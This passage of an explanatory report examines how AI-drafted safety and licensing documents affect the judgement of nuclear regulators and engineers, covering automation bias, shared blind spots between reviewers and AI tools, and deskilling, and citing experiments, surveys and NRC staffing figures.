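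Splitting the difference between the engineer's estimate and the AI's is best only if the two are equally reliable and their errors are independent. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the engineer's, she should give its estimate a weight of 80 per cent, because the ideal weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, which gives 4 ÷ (4 + 1). If both worked from the same faulty measurement, no weighting would correct the result. Many findings can't be averaged because they are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a worn seal caused the pump to fail.

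The pathology professionals gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own, and slightly more under time pressure, so they did not underuse it in this sense. But they also moved towards its estimates when these were inaccurate, although less far. An average weight of about half therefore doesn't prove that they relied on the AI appropriately. Someone who follows good advice closely and ignores bad advice could have the same average as someone who moves halfway towards the advice every time, but would make better decisions.

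More experienced professionals relied on the AI less. This protects them when the AI is wrong, but it could make them less accurate when the AI is right.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably how hard the advice is to check. When an AI system marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can examine that spot herself. When a language model proposes a diagnosis in several paragraphs, checking it may take nearly as much thought as making a diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended reasoning, but says nobody has tested the idea directly. The chest pain trial also shows that language models can help with some kinds of decisions.

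If the explanation is right, the benefits will vary within a single safety review. When a model flags two documents that give different pressure limits for the same valve, the engineer can easily check by opening both. Advice that a cooling system has adequate margin is much harder to check, and an engineer may not be able to tell whether it is good without redoing the analysis.

Studies also disagree because they compare different things. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Someone could cite the first comparison as evidence that assistance works, or the second as evidence that it fails.

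The right comparison depends on the agency's options. If an official must make the decision, the agency should ask whether officials decide better with the tool than without it. Comparing their decisions with those of the AI alone is still useful because it shows how much good advice officials fail to use, as it did in the trial with complex written cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but better at creating something, such as a piece of text. AI drafting involves both, so a model may help an official write a clearer safety evaluation while making her worse at deciding whether the reactor is safe. Most of the experiments concerned decisions, and they predate today's models, so the finding is a limited basis for prediction, but it is a reason to measure writing and judgement separately.

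The alternative to an AI draft may be a draft by a junior colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. An agency whose senior engineers sign drafts by junior staff may therefore already have much the same problem, and comparing AI drafts with starting without a draft would exaggerate how much AI adds to it.

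## Do findings from cockpits and clinics apply to regulators and safety engineers?

The causes of automation bias probably carry over to regulatory work, because an engineer reading a draft has the same limited attention as a pilot or a doctor. The error rates may differ, because regulators usually have more time, work with more colleagues and have to give written reasons. Experiments with officials have found less deference to AI than many people feared, but these experiments tested short predictions rather than long drafts.

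### Slow work on long documents

Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argues that slow review protects judgement in some ways and weakens it in others. A technical review can take months and a licensing proceeding years, so a reviewer has time to recheck a calculation or ask a colleague. Managers oversee the staff's work, and someone else may verify the result if the technical issue is new. Reviewers must also write down their reasons, which makes them engage with the evidence and gives others something to challenge.

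None of these protections is guaranteed. Even with months to work, staff may have little time for each page. The Potomac investigation gathered 19,000 pages of evidence. At three minutes a page, one person would need 950 hours, or about 24 working weeks, just to read them. Stein points out that nuclear submissions are also too dense for anyone to grasp in full, which gives staff a strong reason to accept a tool's report that nothing is missing. They may come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no problem.

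It is also unclear how much extra time improves judgement. Stein cites two sets of experiments on risky choices, one of which found that time pressure had little effect on decisions that could only bring gains but did affect decisions that could bring losses. Choosing between gambles is not much like reading a safety analysis, so the hospital clinicians who became less accurate with biased AI are more relevant. They worked through written cases without the usual time pressure of a clinic and still followed the AI.

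Writing down reasons protects a reviewer's judgement only if she works them out herself. If she copies the model's justification into the file, the record will look just as thorough, but nobody will have tested the argument by writing it.

Stein's main worry is that an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time may do the most damage after its users get used to checking its work and rarely finding an error. He expects this habit to form over months or years. If so, testing reviewers in the week a tool arrives would show little about how they will work two years later. This is plausible, but the research he cites comes mostly from other fields and covers much shorter periods. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, students did not make significantly more errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses from the aid.

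The last weakness is divided responsibility. If four people sign a safety evaluation, each may assume that one of the others checked the AI's work. Stein uses two incidents from the 2003 Iraq war to show how an organisation can undermine human oversight. Operators of the US Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, because the system had classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis attributed the incidents to unwarranted trust in the classifications, which it traced to training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. The operators had less than a minute to decide, so the incidents are weak evidence about slow review, but they are better evidence that an employer can train competent people to stop questioning a machine.

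Stein argues by analogy from other fields. He acknowledges that direct evidence on AI-assisted nuclear review "remains limited" because agencies have only begun to use it, and he calls his contribution anticipatory. Yet he concludes, more boldly, that relying on accurate automation changes people's behaviour in "predictable, consequential ways". The experiments from other fields support "consequential" better than "predictable", because the size of the effect varied a great deal between them. Stein also has no measurements from a licensing office.

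### Do more reviewers solve the problem?

An agency that worries about missed errors can add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each of them misses a share m of the wrong drafts, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, knowing that one reviewer missed an error says nothing about whether the other did. If r is 1, they always miss the same ones. Then

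share of wrong drafts that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The table uses a miss rate of 60 per cent for each reviewer.

| Second reviewer | Correlation | Wrong drafts that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 0 | 36% | 40% |
| Partly shares the first reviewer's blind spots | 0.5 | 48% | 20% |
| Follows the first reviewer | 1 | 60% | 0% |

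With a correlation of 0.5, the agency pays for a full second review but gets only half the benefit of an independent one.

Reviewers who work separately can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, online workers missed 18 per cent of misspelt values and 69 per cent of conceptual errors, which require understanding to catch. If two such people checked the same figures separately, and their misses were independent within each type of error, about 3 per cent of the misspelt values and 48 per cent of the conceptual errors would get past both.

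A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. If each checks less because the other will also check, and their individual miss rates rise from 60 to 77 per cent, together they will miss about 59 per cent of wrong drafts even if they work independently. That is hardly better than the 60 per cent missed by one reviewer who knows that nobody else will check.

Skitka tested the effect of a second person in an experiment for NASA in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They did the same joystick, map and gauge task as in her earlier experiment, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, steering and pressing all the buttons. The other acted as co-pilot, helping to watch the map and gauges while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were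 responsible for monitoring.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. Two people watching independently, each missing events at the average rate of 31 per cent, would both have missed only about one event in ten.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports that teams and individuals in the experiment were equally likely to make both kinds of error. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because a study of 48 pairs and 48 individuals could have missed a modest benefit of working in pairs. The pairs may also have done no better because the co-pilots' arithmetic distracted them, or because of social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people working in groups of three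 made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

In the same experiment, students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference.

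A parallel NASA study found that professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors. It included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

A regulator's reviewers differ from these crews in ways that could make a second person more or less useful. They have different specialities, so a pump engineer and an electrical engineer may miss quite different things. If they miss the same things less often than they would by chance, the correlation between their misses is negative and the pair will do better than 36 per cent. But the second reviewer often receives the file with the first reviewer's conclusion already in it. She may then anchor on her colleague's answer as well as the model's, and her colleague's may look like independent support for the model's.

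Clearer personal responsibility might help, but it is hard to create. Stein cites experiments in which people who had internalised their accountability made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following procedure did not protect them as well. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without either causing the other. Adding a signature line to an agency's form won't necessarily make anyone feel responsible.

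### When two checks share a source

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several safeguards at once. For example, a flood can disable two backup pumps if both are in the same basement. An AI draft can have a similar effect on its reviewers, because they all start from the same account with the same omissions.

The problem can also arise between a company and its regulator. Suppose a company drafts a licence application with one language model, and the regulator checks it with a tool built on the same model. If the model tends to misread a certain standard, the tool may misread it in the same way and find nothing wrong. The engineer would see that the application and the check agree, and could reasonably but wrongly count them as two independent sources.

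Two different models can repeat the same error if they search the same documents. Gordian, the tool in the Energy Department's trial, could search the NRC's document database, and the NRC's own SimplifAI also answers from NRC documents. If an old evaluation in the database contained a pressure limit that the agency had since lowered, Gordian could cite that evaluation in an application, and SimplifAI could return it when an engineer asked whether the limit was correct. Both answers would cite a real document but give an outdated limit.

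Suppose, for illustration, that an application contains ten errors and the regulator's tool would normally flag seven, leaving three. If five of the ten come from a cause that the tool shares, it will flag none of those and, on average, 3.5 of the other five. That leaves an average of 6.5 errors, more than twice as many. The harm could be greater still if the engineer checks less carefully because the tool has found so little.

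If the applicant and the regulator use the same model, it won't necessarily repeat an error. The regulator's tool may have other documents and instructions, and a model told to look for faults may notice one that it would have made when writing. Using a different supplier's model probably reduces shared errors but may not eliminate them, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Stein points out that common-cause AI errors can stay invisible when staff review conclusions one at a time. If one application cites the outdated pressure limit, it looks like an isolated slip, but an agency that saw the same citation in six applications would be more likely to notice the common source.

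### How officials respond to AI advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in public sector decisions and did not find it. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

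A second experiment had the same result, but participants also showed what the researchers call selective adherence, following advice when it fits a stereotype. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. A third experiment, with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

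These results are reassuring only about one kind of automation bias, deferring to a machine more than to a human expert. An agency needs to know whether a wrong draft makes its reviewers more likely to reach the wrong conclusion than having no draft would. The results don't show this, because people could follow algorithms and experts equally and still follow both far too much.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock version of a system the Dutch police were developing. In an online survey, the officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help seal off the area. The system predicted the offenders' escape routes, and the officers chose between two locations. Only some of the predictions agreed with the officers' professional intuition, and only some came with an explanation.

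The officers trusted the system more when its advice matched what they already thought, and they tended to follow the advice they trusted. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that the officers showed confirmation bias rather than blind trust in AI.

This helps when the officer is right and the system is wrong. If the officer is wrong, he will tend to reject a correct recommendation that could have corrected him. If both are wrong in the same way, the system's agreement may make him more confident in his mistake. Selten and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about fairness: officers' discretion may correct faulty AI, but it also limits how far fair AI can correct officers' biases.

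The experiment depended on the officers having a view of their own. An experienced officer can picture where a burglar would run as soon as he hears the address. A reviewer who opens a 200-page draft on an unfamiliar reactor may have no view yet for the draft to contradict. The two sets of findings may therefore be compatible. Officials may resist AI advice where they already have an opinion and accept it where the draft gives them their first one.

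More experienced officials may not know when to trust a system either. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared how retired police officers and lay users responded to a system that predicts crime, with explanations given as text, pictures or both. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and none of the explanations led people to trust the system appropriately.

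People may also act differently at work than they do in a survey. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in a simulator. A police officer who disregards a predicted escape route in an online scenario might follow it at night with a dispatcher waiting. Regulators who sincerely say they always validate AI output could likewise be wrong about their own habits.

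### The workplace survey

Companies have started using AI for workplace safety documents, such as hazard assessments and the procedures for shutting down a machine before repairs. These texts are close to what regulators write and inspect. In October and November 2026, trade magazines reported a survey in which 36 per cent of workers said they had seen errors in AI-generated safety documents and 20 per cent said they had seen an adverse outcome linked to one.

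TRADESAFE sponsored the survey and published it on 6 October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026). The company sells lockout/tagout devices, which keep machines switched off during repairs, so it stands to profit from concern about safety procedures. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that TRADESAFE polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September. The article does not explain how TRADESAFE recruited them, so the percentages may not represent workers in those industries.

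The 36 per cent is less alarming than it sounds because of how the question was worded. As the article paraphrases it, an error could be an outdated requirement, a missing hazard step or a vague instruction. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) adds incorrect information to that list. A missing step can kill someone, but most workers have probably seen vague instructions in documents written by people. The figure can't show that AI made safety documents worse without answers to the same question about human-written ones.

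The adverse outcomes were mostly less serious than injuries. Eleven per cent of workers reported a near miss, 7 per cent a minor injury, 6 per cent a failed inspection, 5 per cent damage to property and 3 per cent a serious injury. These add up to more than 20 per cent, so some workers must have reported more than one outcome. Workers also judged for themselves whether an error in the document had contributed, and some could have described the same event.

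It is also unclear how many of them knew which documents AI had helped to write. Only 31 per cent of frontline workers said they could see how their employer produces safety documents, compared with 76 per cent of company leaders. Yet 399 of the 514 respondents (78 per cent) counted as having this visibility. The survey may have reached few frontline workers or asked about visibility in two different ways.

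Of those 399 people, 51 per cent said their organisation uses generative AI to help write safety documents. Overall, 49 per cent said someone independently reviews the AI's output before use, but the answer depended heavily on the respondent's job.

| Role | Said AI-drafted documents get an independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
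| Safety professionals | 23% |

TRADESAFE's vice president, Herbert Post, suggested that leaders may believe in checks that workers don't see. That would fit Stein's concern about divided responsibility, since leaders who assume the safety department has checked a document have no reason to check it themselves. But safety professionals may define "independent" more strictly. Some of them may review the drafts themselves and not count their own check as independent. The article doesn't report how many safety professionals took part, so the 23 per cent could come from only a few dozen people.

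The survey also included a small experiment on blame. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake and led to a serious injury. TRADESAFE randomly varied whether a person had written the procedure, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it without review. When nobody had reviewed the AI draft, 56 per cent blamed company leadership or the safety department, compared with 49 per cent for the human-written procedure and 39 per cent for the reviewed AI draft.

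TRADESAFE assigned the versions at random, so this comparison is sounder than the rest of the survey, although it measures opinions about an imaginary accident. The procedure was wrong in all three versions, but fewer people blamed the leadership or the safety department when a review had taken place, even though the review had missed the mistake. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid blame could therefore benefit from a review even if it doesn't catch any mistakes.

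The National Safety Council (2026) and Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety software, surveyed 1,053 people working in safety, operations and risk management. Of these, 65 per cent named overreliance on AI as a key risk, and 42 per cent said their organisations were fully ready to deploy AI. These answers measure concern and confidence, not how often respondents open the source behind a draft.

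## Do reviewers and engineers lose skill when AI writes the first draft?

Reviewers and engineers may lose skill, but none of the measurements come from a safety agency, and the two main medical studies disagree. After AI became routine in their clinics, experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths without it than they had before, while doctors in Norway showed no clear loss after they stopped using a similar tool. The evidence that AI help reduces learning is a little stronger. In a randomised experiment, programmers who had AI help learned less about an unfamiliar tool than those who worked without it.

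An agency can lose skill because its experienced reviewers get out of practice, its recruits never learn the work, or the people who know the work leave. AI drafting could plausibly cause the first two. Departures usually have other causes, but they make both problems worse because fewer people remain who can catch a bad draft or teach a recruit to write a good one.

### Hard cases without the easy ones

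Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and expected a human operator to take over when something went wrong. Handling an unusual fault requires more skill than normal running, but automation removes the daily practice that operators need to stay skilled.

Some of her argument concerns physical control, such as adjusting a process without making it swing back and forth, and has little bearing on people who review documents. Her points about knowledge are much more relevant to them. She argued that people recall what they know more easily if they use it often, and that they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing what happens. She expected operators who had learned only in a classroom to understand little of the material and remember less. If the same is true of safety reviewers,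 reading old evaluations will not fully replace writing new ones.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were working well partly because their operators had once run them by hand. The plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Agencies that adopt drafting tools now are in a similar position. Their senior reviewers learned the job by writing evaluations themselves, so a successful trial with those reviewers provides little evidence of how the tool will work with people who have never written one.

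Removing the easy work can also make the difficult work harder. Suppose an engineer reviews twenty routine requests to change pump maintenance schedules, and learns from them how often such pumps fail and which records tend to conflict. When the next request contains a strange vibration reading, she can compare it with what she has already seen. If a model had drafted the first twenty and she had only skimmed them, she might not have noticed that the reading was strange.

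### Does existing skill decay?

Pilots are a useful comparison because they have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

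Nobody had tested the pilots before they got used to automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Still, it suggests that thinking skills may be easier to lose than manual ones, and a safety reviewer's work is almost entirely thinking.

The best-known evidence from AI comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. According to Sánchez, they compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before and 22.4 per cent after. If the patients were alike in both periods, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

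The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The link with AI remained after they adjusted for several such differences, but they could adjust only for those they had measured. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution in interpreting the result, and Sánchez calls it an early signal.

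Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

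| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced | Norwegian trial, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the later test took place | While AI was in routine use | After AI had gone | After AI had gone |

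Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared when the statistical model accounted for differences between individual doctors.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they largely ignored the tool, they had little chance to become dependent on it, so we can't tell from their results what happens to experts who rely on AI.

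An unchanged score could mean that the inexperienced doctors improved less than they would have without AI. Their first-phase and last-phase procedures were about 17 months apart on average, and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. The trial had no group that trained without AI to show by how much. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

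Both studies could be right, because they tested people at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while using it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the tool is gone. They also cite an earlier finding that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks in the morning may search less actively in the afternoon without them, but recover the habit of searching after a few weeks without AI.

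Regulators are more likely to resemble the Polish doctors. An agency that uses AI for some files will probably keep using it, and its reviewers will alternate between files with and without AI drafts. A temporary loss of skill would then last as long as the tool stayed in use.

### Do newcomers learn less?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who complete a task with AI also learn how to do it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library that lets a program do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution, while the other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

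The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. It was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time. The score gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the quiz questions most similar to finding faults in a draft.

Mistakes probably explain much of the difference. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out their causes, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Similarly, if an engineer writes the first version of a safety evaluation and gives two different values for the same pressure, she has to go back to the calculations to find out why. If AI writes a draft that gives the same value throughout, she has no such reason to check, even if the value is wrong.

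How people used the assistant also mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| What the person did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
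| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The two people with the highest scores worked in a similar way to a recruit who starts from an AI draft and questions it afterwards, but this doesn't show that the approach is safe for recruits. There were only two of them, and they chose to work that way, so they may have been more curious or more able from the start. To find out whether the questions made the difference, researchers would have to assign people to ask them.

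The experiment measured learning within about an hour, and the programmers did not need Trio for their jobs. A new engineer who will have to defend her evaluations for years has a much better reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin also did not compare AI help with help from a person. New engineers have long started from a colleague's old evaluation, and nobody knows whether they learn less from an AI draft.

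More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, according to the paper, although Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, describes them as mostly junior. At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average, so the problem may not be limited to recruits. A reviewer with twenty years of work on water-cooled reactors is in some respects a beginner when the first molten-salt design arrives, and she could sign an AI-drafted evaluation of it without learning much about molten salt.

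Other research has found that the benefit of AI often disappears when people stop using it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did better at data science while using AI but not afterwards. Wiles and colleagues compared the tool to an "exoskeleton". This is not deskilling, because the consultants were no worse than when they started. But a manager who saw only their assisted work could easily think they had learned data science.

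Comparing people's work with and without AI is not enough to show what they have learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they could not. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so AI may explain only part of the gap. An agency that compared its engineers' AI-assisted reports with their results on an unaided test would have the same problem.

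### What people say about their own effort

Surveys often appear alongside these studies as evidence of deskilling, but they don't measure loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin mention one in which office workers and other professionals reported less mental effort when using generative AI, and another that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking. They point out that neither survey can show whether AI caused the result. People who dislike thinking a problem through may use AI more.

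An engineer who no longer formats tables by hand saves effort without losing useful practice, but she does lose practice she needs if she also stops working out whether the numbers in them are plausible. A survey that measures only effort would not distinguish between the two cases.

Two other publications report concerns about deskilling, but neither shows that anyone has become worse at the job. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed specialists in lung procedures about how they perceive the risk, and *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) lists the deskilling of regulatory staff among the possible effects of AI. Specialists may be able to notice which tasks they no longer practise, but they can't easily tell what they have begun to miss.

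### Is writing the document part of the safety work?

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf make a more basic objection to AI drafting. They argue that companies selling drafting tools misunderstand the main purpose of a nuclear licence application, which is to make sure that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and can control them. The application records the understanding they reached while preparing it.

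To prepare a safety case, engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely it is, compare possible designs and explain why the one they chose is safe enough. British nuclear guidance requires the operator to demonstrate that it understands the hazards of its site. Submitting a flawless document written by a model does little to show this, because the regulator can't tell whether anyone at the plant could have made the argument or would know what to do if one of its assumptions failed.

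The AI Now Institute wants the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting, as it explains in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*. Guerra and Khlaaf do not oppose nuclear power, though. In the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says that nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and learning from what goes wrong.

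The argument is persuasive for some parts of an application and much less so for others. An engineer who uses a model to choose which accidents to consider skips work that would have taught her about the plant, but she learns very little from moving a finished analysis from one agency's format to another's. A complete ban would rule out both uses. The Energy Department's trial of the drafting tool Gordian was mostly format conversion, based on a safety analysis that experts had written.

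Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that even the smallest mistakes in licensing could have catastrophic consequences. That is possible, but they describe several layers of protection in nuclear safety, which exist so that one mistake does not lead to disaster. Loss of understanding is probably the greater danger, because it could weaken several layers at once. Operators who don't know why a limit exists may be slower to notice that they are approaching it and to respond.

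They do not measure how much engineers learn from writing, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports them only indirectly. It suggests that people who let AI do the work understand it less, but also that some people can understand work they did not produce if they question it closely enough.

Supporters of drafting tools reply that experts are scarce and spend too much of their time on paperwork. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a commentary on the Gordian trial, accepts that preparing documents is a bottleneck and that a tool which cuts weeks to days is worth having. An engineer who gets three weeks back could examine an unusual accident she would otherwise have had no time for, and might well learn more from it than from writing up the routine ones.

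The same commentary objects to the Energy Department's statement that a "reviewing agent", which would be another AI system, would check whether AI-generated documents were ready to submit. If one model writes the document and another approves it, experts save time but don't learn about the plant by writing or checking the document. The reply therefore works only if they spend that time on other analysis of the same plant, and an employer under pressure may instead give them another application or employ fewer of them.

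Supporters, including the NRC's chief AI officer, also hope that AI will let newer employees draw on decades of institutional experience. This could be a real improvement. A recruit who asks why the agency accepted a certain type of valve in 1994 may get the original evaluation in seconds, whereas before she might not have known it existed. If she then reads the reasoning and tests it against the new design, she is learning much as the programmers who asked about concepts did.

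The model can find only what somebody wrote down. A 1994 evaluation, for example, may record that the test results were acceptable but omit that the reviewer visited the laboratory twice because he did not trust the first results. A colleague who was there could tell a later reviewer about the visits, as long as that colleague still works at the agency.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's missing staff

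Many of those colleagues have left. The NRC's staff fell 16 per cent, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to an opinion article on the website Freedom Bunker that quotes a September 2026 report by the congressional auditor GAO. About 740 people left and 270 joined. In the 2025 financial year, 12.4 per cent of the staff left, up from 7.6 per cent the year before.

AI did not cause these losses. The decline began more than a year before the agency introduced SimplifAI, its in-house drafting tool. Retirements and resignations accounted for nine in ten departures, and the agency dismissed only four people. A federal hiring freeze then made it hard to replace departing staff. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that nuclear companies are hiring the agency's staff for far more than the government pays.

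The number of departures doesn't measure how much knowledge the NRC lost. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, "including many senior executives and subject matter experts", and had added only 59. His figures cover a shorter period than GAO's, so they don't contradict them. He did not say how many of the 510 were experts, but retirements tend to remove the most experienced people. More employees could leave. According to FEDweek, an inspector general's report found that a third of the NRC's employees were eligible to retire, twice the government-wide average, and that hiring someone took 148 days on average.

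Most stakeholders and NRC officials told GAO they were not concerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. They deal with its reviewers regularly and would probably notice if the work got much worse. But the officials were judging their own agency, half the stakeholders had hired former NRC staff, and late reviews are much easier to notice than missed hazards. GAO considered it too soon to assess whether the agency's new ways of working had made up for the people it lost.

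Those new ways of working are meant to save labour, and NRC officials told GAO that efficiency measures could reduce staffing needs by about 300 full-time positions. AI is only one of those measures. At the May hearing, a senator welcomed the prospect of finishing more licensing work faster and with fewer staff, according to the transcript from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026). FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that other lawmakers and some of the agency's leaders had doubts about the pursuit of efficiency. Drafting tools are claimed to free experts for harder analysis, but if the NRC turns the saved hours into 300 fewer positions, those hours will not be available for it.

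Losses from attrition also build up. If 12.4 per cent of staff left every year and everyone was equally likely to go, only about half of today's employees would remain after five years. At the earlier rate of 7.6 per cent, about two-thirds would. The higher rate may not last, since new hires were outnumbering departures again by the spring of 2026. But the new hires, unlike most of the people they replace, will learn the job with a drafting tool available.

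New staff therefore won't immediately be as good at catching errors as the people they replace, and the loss may be hard to see. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggested that a usually accurate tool can hide most of the difference between inexperienced and experienced people until the tool makes a serious mistake.

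## Which safeguards keep the reviewer's judgement independent?

The best-tested safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In some experiments, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they also made less use of right advice, and their final decisions did not always improve. Most other safeguards have weaker evidence, and almost none of it comes from a safety agency.

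Stein proposes five controls for AI-assisted nuclear reviews. He has not tested them in a licensing office, and the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work.

| Stein's proposed control | What it would involve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | A qualified reviewer assesses an important issue before seeing the AI's conclusion | Tests in medicine and online tasks, with mixed results |
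| Stated uncertainty and limits | The draft shows its assumptions and how close a result is to a limit | One test of a simple confidence figure found no clear benefit |
| Traceable evidence | Every finding links to the requirement and document behind it | Indirect, from research on how easy advice is to check |
| Manual review exercises | Staff do selected reviews without AI | A proposal only |
| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgement, and the agency tracks how reviewers behave | Accountability helped students but not pilots; airports already test screeners with planted images |

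### Judging before seeing the draft

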